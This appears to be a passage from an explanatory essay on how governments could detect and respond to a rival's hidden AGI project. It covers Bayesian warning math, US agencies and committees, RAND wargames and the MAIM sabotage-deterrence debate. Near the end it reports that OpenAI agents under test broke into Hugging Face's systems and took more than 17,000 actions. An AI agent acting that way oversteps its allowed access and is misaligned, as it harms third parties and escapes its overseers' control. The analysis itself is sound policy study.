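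Public sources cannot establish what the classified assessments said, whether anyone briefed Trump or his staff on DeepSeek before the market fell, or how many chips the company had in total. So they can't show whether the agencies missed R1 or foresaw it but failed to get the warning to policymakers.

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The estimate covers only released models, which can lag behind private ones. Relying on it could also repeat the mistake of 1947, when analysts assumed that the rival would follow the American timetable at the same pace. A Chinese laboratory that found a different method, or stole the American one, could catch up much faster than the average lag implies.

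### How far one sign should change an estimate

An example with invented numbers helps show how much weight a sign deserves. Suppose analysts think there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has a hidden project. They watch for a sign that appears 70 percent of the time if there is a project and 10 percent of the time if there isn't.

Out of 1,000 such situations, 50 would involve a hidden project, and the indicator would appear in 35 of those. It would also appear in 95 of the 950 situations without one. Only 35 of the 130 sightings would therefore come from actual projects, so a single sighting raises the chance of a project from 5 to about 27 percent. Because hidden projects are rare, most sightings are false alarms even though the indicator is seven times more likely to appear when there is a project.

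A second, independent sighting would occur in 24.5 of those 35 cases and 9.5 of the 95, which raises the chance to about 72 percent. If the analysts look once and see nothing, the chance falls from 5 percent to about 1.7 percent, or 15 in 870. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the chance was already low and the indicator misses three projects in ten.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions:

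| Assumption | After one sighting | After two sightings | After looking once and seeing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 27% | 72% | 1.7% |
| Both sightings come from one source | 27% | 27% | 1.7% |
| A rival with no project plants signs, so the indicator appears 40% of the time | 8% | 14% | 2.6% |
| A rival with a project hides it, so the indicator appears 20% of the time | 10% | 17% | 4.5% |
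| The starting chance is 1%, not 5% | 7% | 33% | 0.3% |

If two agencies report the same satellite picture, the second report adds nothing. Reports that only partly share a source are more common and harder to spot. Suppose two analysts rely on the same contractor, so that after a first sighting, a second would follow 90 percent of the time if there is a project and 60 percent of the time if there isn't. Two sightings then raise the chance of a project only to about 36 percent.

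Separate sources can also share an error. If the radioactivity detected in September 1949 had come from a volcano, several planes flying through the same cloud would all have found it, so extra flights alone could not have ruled out a volcano. Chemists ruled it out by identifying recent products of nuclear fission in the samples.

A rival may plant false signs to look stronger than it is. Burr notes that after Truman's announcement, the Soviets tried to give the impression that they had had the bomb since 1947. A rival that has a project is more likely to hide it, in which case a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that no project exists. Analysts can also be wrong without being deceived. The former Soviet spymaster Pavel Sudoplatov suggested that the Soviets had misled the West about their uranium, but Steury traces the analysts' confidence to the old geological surveys.

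The probability that analysts start with matters as much as anything they observe, and for AGI they have almost no history to base it on. Betts repeats a story about a British official who retired in 1950 after 47 years of denying every prediction of war. He said he had been wrong only twice. Starting from a low probability of war made him right most of the time, but he missed both world wars.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

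The Soviet atomic bomb programme needed materials with few other uses, so 30 tons of pure calcium a month was strong evidence. Analysts who had trusted it would have come closer to the right date for the first Soviet bomb. The chips and electricity that an AI project needs have many ordinary buyers, so demand for them is weaker evidence.

The Soviets also had to test their bomb, and the test left debris for chemists to examine. Training a model produces a file, which its owner can test on machines inside the same building, copy to another site and use without releasing anything for a foreign laboratory to analyse.

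In 1949, less than three weeks after finding radioactive debris on an air filter, the American government was nearly certain that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. With a hidden AI model, analysts might spend months between 27 and 72 percent sure that it exists. The closest equivalent to fallout would be the effects of using the model, such as a series of break-ins to well-defended networks, but these might look like the work of skilled human hackers.

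## From warning to decision

Analysts who suspect that a rival has a hidden project must tell someone who can act on it, even if they are far from sure. In the United States, several agencies track foreign AI, and it is hard to tell from public documents which would issue the warning.

### Who would give the warning

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) calls on the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, the National Security Council and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security. Most of that work is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it the agencies have done.

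A week after the plan came out, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told The Washington Times (2025) that the intelligence agencies had historically not monitored technological and economic targets well enough. The newspaper described preventing technological surprise as key to the CIA's preparations for advanced AI. Ellis thought AGI could be "a true game changer" but would not say which approaches to it the agency was studying.

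The White House had asked CAISI to check whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points, but its testers also measured the models' ability. In September 2025 they published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, the newest of which had been public for about six weeks. The best American models beat the newest one on almost every test, by the widest margins in software engineering and cyber tasks. Such tests can calm an exaggerated fear like the one that followed R1, but they can't reveal a model that DeepSeek hasn't released.

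To judge what a rival might have soon, the government relies on the American lead in AI. According to the White House plan, the risks in American models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". An executive order of June 2026 builds on this idea. It sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Officials should therefore learn early what a Chinese model could do to a power company's network the following year. But this works only while the rival is behind and developing AI in a similar way.

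In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, part of the annual defence law enacted in December 2025, Congress told the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee's duties include assessing whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and developing ways to defend against their use of it. It must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part of the report open to the public. That report will be the first good evidence of what the committee has done.

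It has gaps as a warning body. All its members come from the Defense Department, so the CIA and the AI companies are not represented. The law does not require it to alert anyone between reports, and its authority expires at the end of 2027.

Another section of the same law requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare. Theft matters for warning because a rival that steals a model can catch up without doing the work that analysts are watching for. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

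Congress had not finished the next round of laws in the autumn of 2026. Vance (2026) reported in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* that the House Intelligence Committee had approved a bill with AI among its priorities. Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's version had only got through committee.

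In October 2026 President Trump changed who receives the warning by announcing a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton also took over the White House's wider work on AI policy, according to DiMolfetta (2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

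This could mean fewer steps between a warning and a decision, since one official now oversees both the intelligence and the policy. It also creates a conflict of interest. Trump said the force would "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, 2026). A report that China had pulled ahead would suggest that Clayton's own policy had failed, and he would decide how seriously to take it.

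Canada's government has at least rehearsed the problem. In the spring of 2025 the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise on AI and national security with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately. Assessing scenarios is planning rather than monitoring, and a smaller country would probably depend on its allies for much of the monitoring.

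### Proposals from outside government

Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report on superpowers and AGI, wants the United States to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance thresholds that frontier systems cross. He also wants officials to run an exercise on when and how they might intervene to stop China from building AGI, and to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. At an online event about the report, he suggested that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres.

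That last suggestion is the most useful for warning, whatever one thinks of the strikes. Officials who set the standard of evidence in advance are less likely to lower it in a panic or raise it to avoid a hard choice.

Jen Easterly, who led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025, would put more weight on speed. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), she proposed a council of technical leaders from the AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. It would meet every week to examine accidents, near misses and new abilities, along with intelligence about Chinese systems. It would then send a classified assessment to a single White House official, who could order more tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

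Stokes's system would develop an assessment over months or years, mostly for planners, while Easterly's is for someone who must decide within a week on incomplete evidence. A body that meets quarterly, like the Defense Department's committee, could miss a change as large as the one between Anthropic's internal models of September and November 2026.

Easterly says her council would need no new agency or law, and points to a similar partnership she built at CISA, in which competing companies shared information about cyber threats. But companies have more at stake when they advise on China's progress in AI than when they report an attack on their networks. A laboratory seeking subsidies or lighter regulation would gain if the government believed that China was close behind. The council would therefore need intelligence officers who could check what the companies told it.

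Frequent meetings would also produce frequent false alarms. If the council checked a single indicator each week, with the 10 percent false-alarm rate of the earlier example, it would see about five false alarms a year even if no rival had a project. Easterly wants members to ask what is "the most dangerous plausible story these signals could be telling us", which is the worst-case analysis that Betts distrusted. She would also require each assessment to include the evidence against its scenarios, which would offer some protection. The official who receives the assessment could begin with a small step, such as further testing.

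One of the incidents that prompted her article shows how hard it can be to interpret the evidence. In the summer of 2026, during a test, a group of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took more than 17,000 actions there. OpenAI did not realise for several days that its own agents were responsible. A government trying to trace a similar break-in to a foreign laboratory's secret model would not have the kind of records OpenAI had.

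### What officials do with a warning

The best public evidence on how governments would move from warning to decision comes from exercises. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had White House officials work through the possible courses of an AI race with China, including the arrival of AGI, according to Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*. RAND has since run many more such exercises. Girven, who works on the RAND series, counted 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios. They took more than 1,400 player hours, or roughly 13 players a run.

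*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company was asking for government support because it had crossed a performance threshold it said amounted to AGI. A facilitator playing the national security adviser led them towards a recommendation for the president.

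Players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. They also gave more serious thought to options that might help American AI but reduce stability in a crisis with China. Players who worried most about the technology's safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

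The same warning led to opposite advice because of a disagreement about whether a short lead in AGI matters. That is a question about the technology, so better intelligence about the Chinese programme would not have settled it. Predd and colleagues found that players wanted the government to be able to answer that question quickly. They also wanted it to be able to check technical claims, including Beijing's timetable and claims made by an American company asking for money.

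Six two-hour discussions can't predict what a president would do. Players faced none of the fatigue or domestic politics of a real crisis, and the warning reached them as part of the game, so the exercise didn't test whether the agencies would have found the programme. Its timetable is still instructive, because a committee that met every three months would have about four meetings before the Chinese programme was due to finish.

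A second RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, begins later in the sequence, when China has suddenly taken the lead in AI for cyber operations. Players do not have a year to speed up American research and must immediately work out how to protect networks that China may be able to enter or may already have entered.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which groups of 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members in an AI crisis. The officials wanted governments to agree in advance on the thresholds at which to escalate. Stokes made the same request of American agencies, though the European exercises did not involve a rival's secret breakthrough.

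### When a warning could start a conflict

Early warning gives a government time to prepare for a rival's breakthrough or to attack the rival's project. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) proposed a deterrent based on the threat of such attacks, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the rival's project, by cyberattack at first and by missile if necessary. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter every state from making such a bid.

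Nuclear deterrence requires a state to know that someone has attacked it, but MAIM requires it to know what a rival is about to achieve, which is much harder. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, raised four objections on this ground in AI Frontiers.

Arnold doubts that chips, data centres and compute show how close a rival is to AGI, since new algorithms, model designs and ways of using data may matter as much. He adds that progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to follow. In the fastest case philosophers have discussed, an AI system would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or even minutes.

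His third objection is that there are too many places to watch. He counts at least a dozen frontier laboratories in the United States, some with several sites, and more in allied countries. China would probably see more of the American effort than the United States would see of China's, because American laboratories are poorly protected and work in an open society, while Chinese ones have close ties to a state that can closely monitor its citizens. Chinese companies do, however, give away many of their models.

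Finally, Arnold argues that the spying itself could cause a crisis. An agent who can observe a laboratory's progress can usually also steal its methods, and the laboratory's government cannot tell which he came to do. That government would also have good reason to spread false information that made its AI look weaker, since this would protect it from sabotage.

In Arnold's account, sabotage after a false alarm could bring retaliation, and a missed detection could leave the rival dominant. A government that hears its rival is close to AGI can wait for better information or attack at once. If it believes that missing a breakthrough would be far worse than attacking by mistake, it will attack on weak evidence. The rival can foresee this, which gives it a reason to strike first.

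A simple calculation shows how strong the pressure is. Let *p* be the chance that the project is real, *M* the harm from ignoring a real one and *F* the harm from sabotaging a harmless one. The expected harm is *p* × *M* from waiting and (1 − *p*) × *F* from sabotage, so sabotage looks better once *p* exceeds *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). In the earlier example, one sighting raised *p* to 27 percent and a second, independent one raised it to 72 percent.

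| What the government believes | Sabotage looks better above | Evidence needed in the earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| A missed detection is three times as costly as a false alarm | 25% | One sighting |
| The two errors are equally costly | 50% | Two sightings |
| A false alarm is three times as costly as a missed detection | 75% | More than two sightings |

The government in the first row would attack after a single sighting, even though 73 percent of such sightings are false alarms. The calculation leaves out the chance that sabotage fails and the damage from retaliation when the project is real, both of which would raise the threshold. It also assumes that waiting brings no new evidence. Waiting usually does, which is the best argument for patience, but a government that expects AI to leap ahead in a few days will think it cannot wait.

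In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to Arnold, agreeing that poor visibility and sudden advances make conflict more likely. But they said these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. States already spy on each other's AI and prepare cyberattacks against it. They argued that MAIM would make this less dangerous by adding agreed steps of escalation, talks about which activities are unacceptable, and ways to verify what each side is doing.

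On speed, they replied to another critic that most projections put months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They proposed treating this research, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help, as the clearest case for sabotage. They said deterrence does not need an exact threshold, since the United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response.

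The first reply is a fair defence of MAIM over doing nothing, but making it means conceding that the monitoring may not work. The choice of automated research makes this problem worse, because satellites cannot see it and even METR, with Anthropic's help, could not measure it with confidence. Inspections might reveal it, but they need the rival's consent. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that the threat of sabotage will eventually lead states to accept inspections. Until then, each side would be basing its threats on evidence that Arnold rightly considers unreliable.

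The threat of sabotage also might not deter anyone. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) points out that a state which halts its programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still push a determined rival towards safer methods and make it spend money on protecting its data centres. But well-protected data centres are harder to spy on, which makes later warnings less reliable.

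The American system that detected the Soviet test raised many false alarms, but they did little harm because an alert led only to more air samples and laboratory work. At MAIM's lowest steps of escalation, a government can likewise seek more information by asking questions or demanding an inspection. But the other side may mistake a middle step, such as a small cyberattack meant as a message, for the start of something larger.

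### Depending less on warning

Frelinger and Mueller would rather limit the damage from being surprised. Their strategy, AGI Rideout, relies on resilience and countermeasures rather than on winning the race or restricting the pace of research. They took the idea from developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, such as missile submarines. Because these submarines would survive a surprise attack, a president did not have to launch on the first report of incoming missiles.

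Resilience reduces *M* in the calculation above. Suppose it reduced the harm from a missed detection from three times that of a false alarm to a third of it. The government would move from the first row of the table to the last, and evidence that would once have justified sabotage would justify only a closer look. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from RAND's centre on AGI, similarly recommends resilience, restraint and mutual assurance in place of threats to attack.

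How much warning the strategy still requires depends on the threat. A government can repair software, keep spare equipment for its power grid and isolate its military networks without knowing which country will build a dangerous cyber weapon, or when. But it needs to know roughly how a new drone or missile defence works before it can design a counter. For threats of this kind, it needs less warning of when a breakthrough will happen but still needs good intelligence about what the rival is doing with it.

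Warning also affects how much a country spends on resilience and how soon. Few governments will pay indefinitely for protection against a danger that has not appeared. A credible report that a rival is a year away from artificial general intelligence might persuade a legislature to fund it when a general argument would not.

The strategy also assumes that a country can prepare well enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a rival's AI could improve itself too fast for any preparation to hold. In that case resilience would help little, and a government would want to know before the process began. If they are wrong, it could learn of the breakthrough several months late and still respond. The players in Two Moonshots disagreed over much the same question, and no exercise or intelligence report has yet resolved it.
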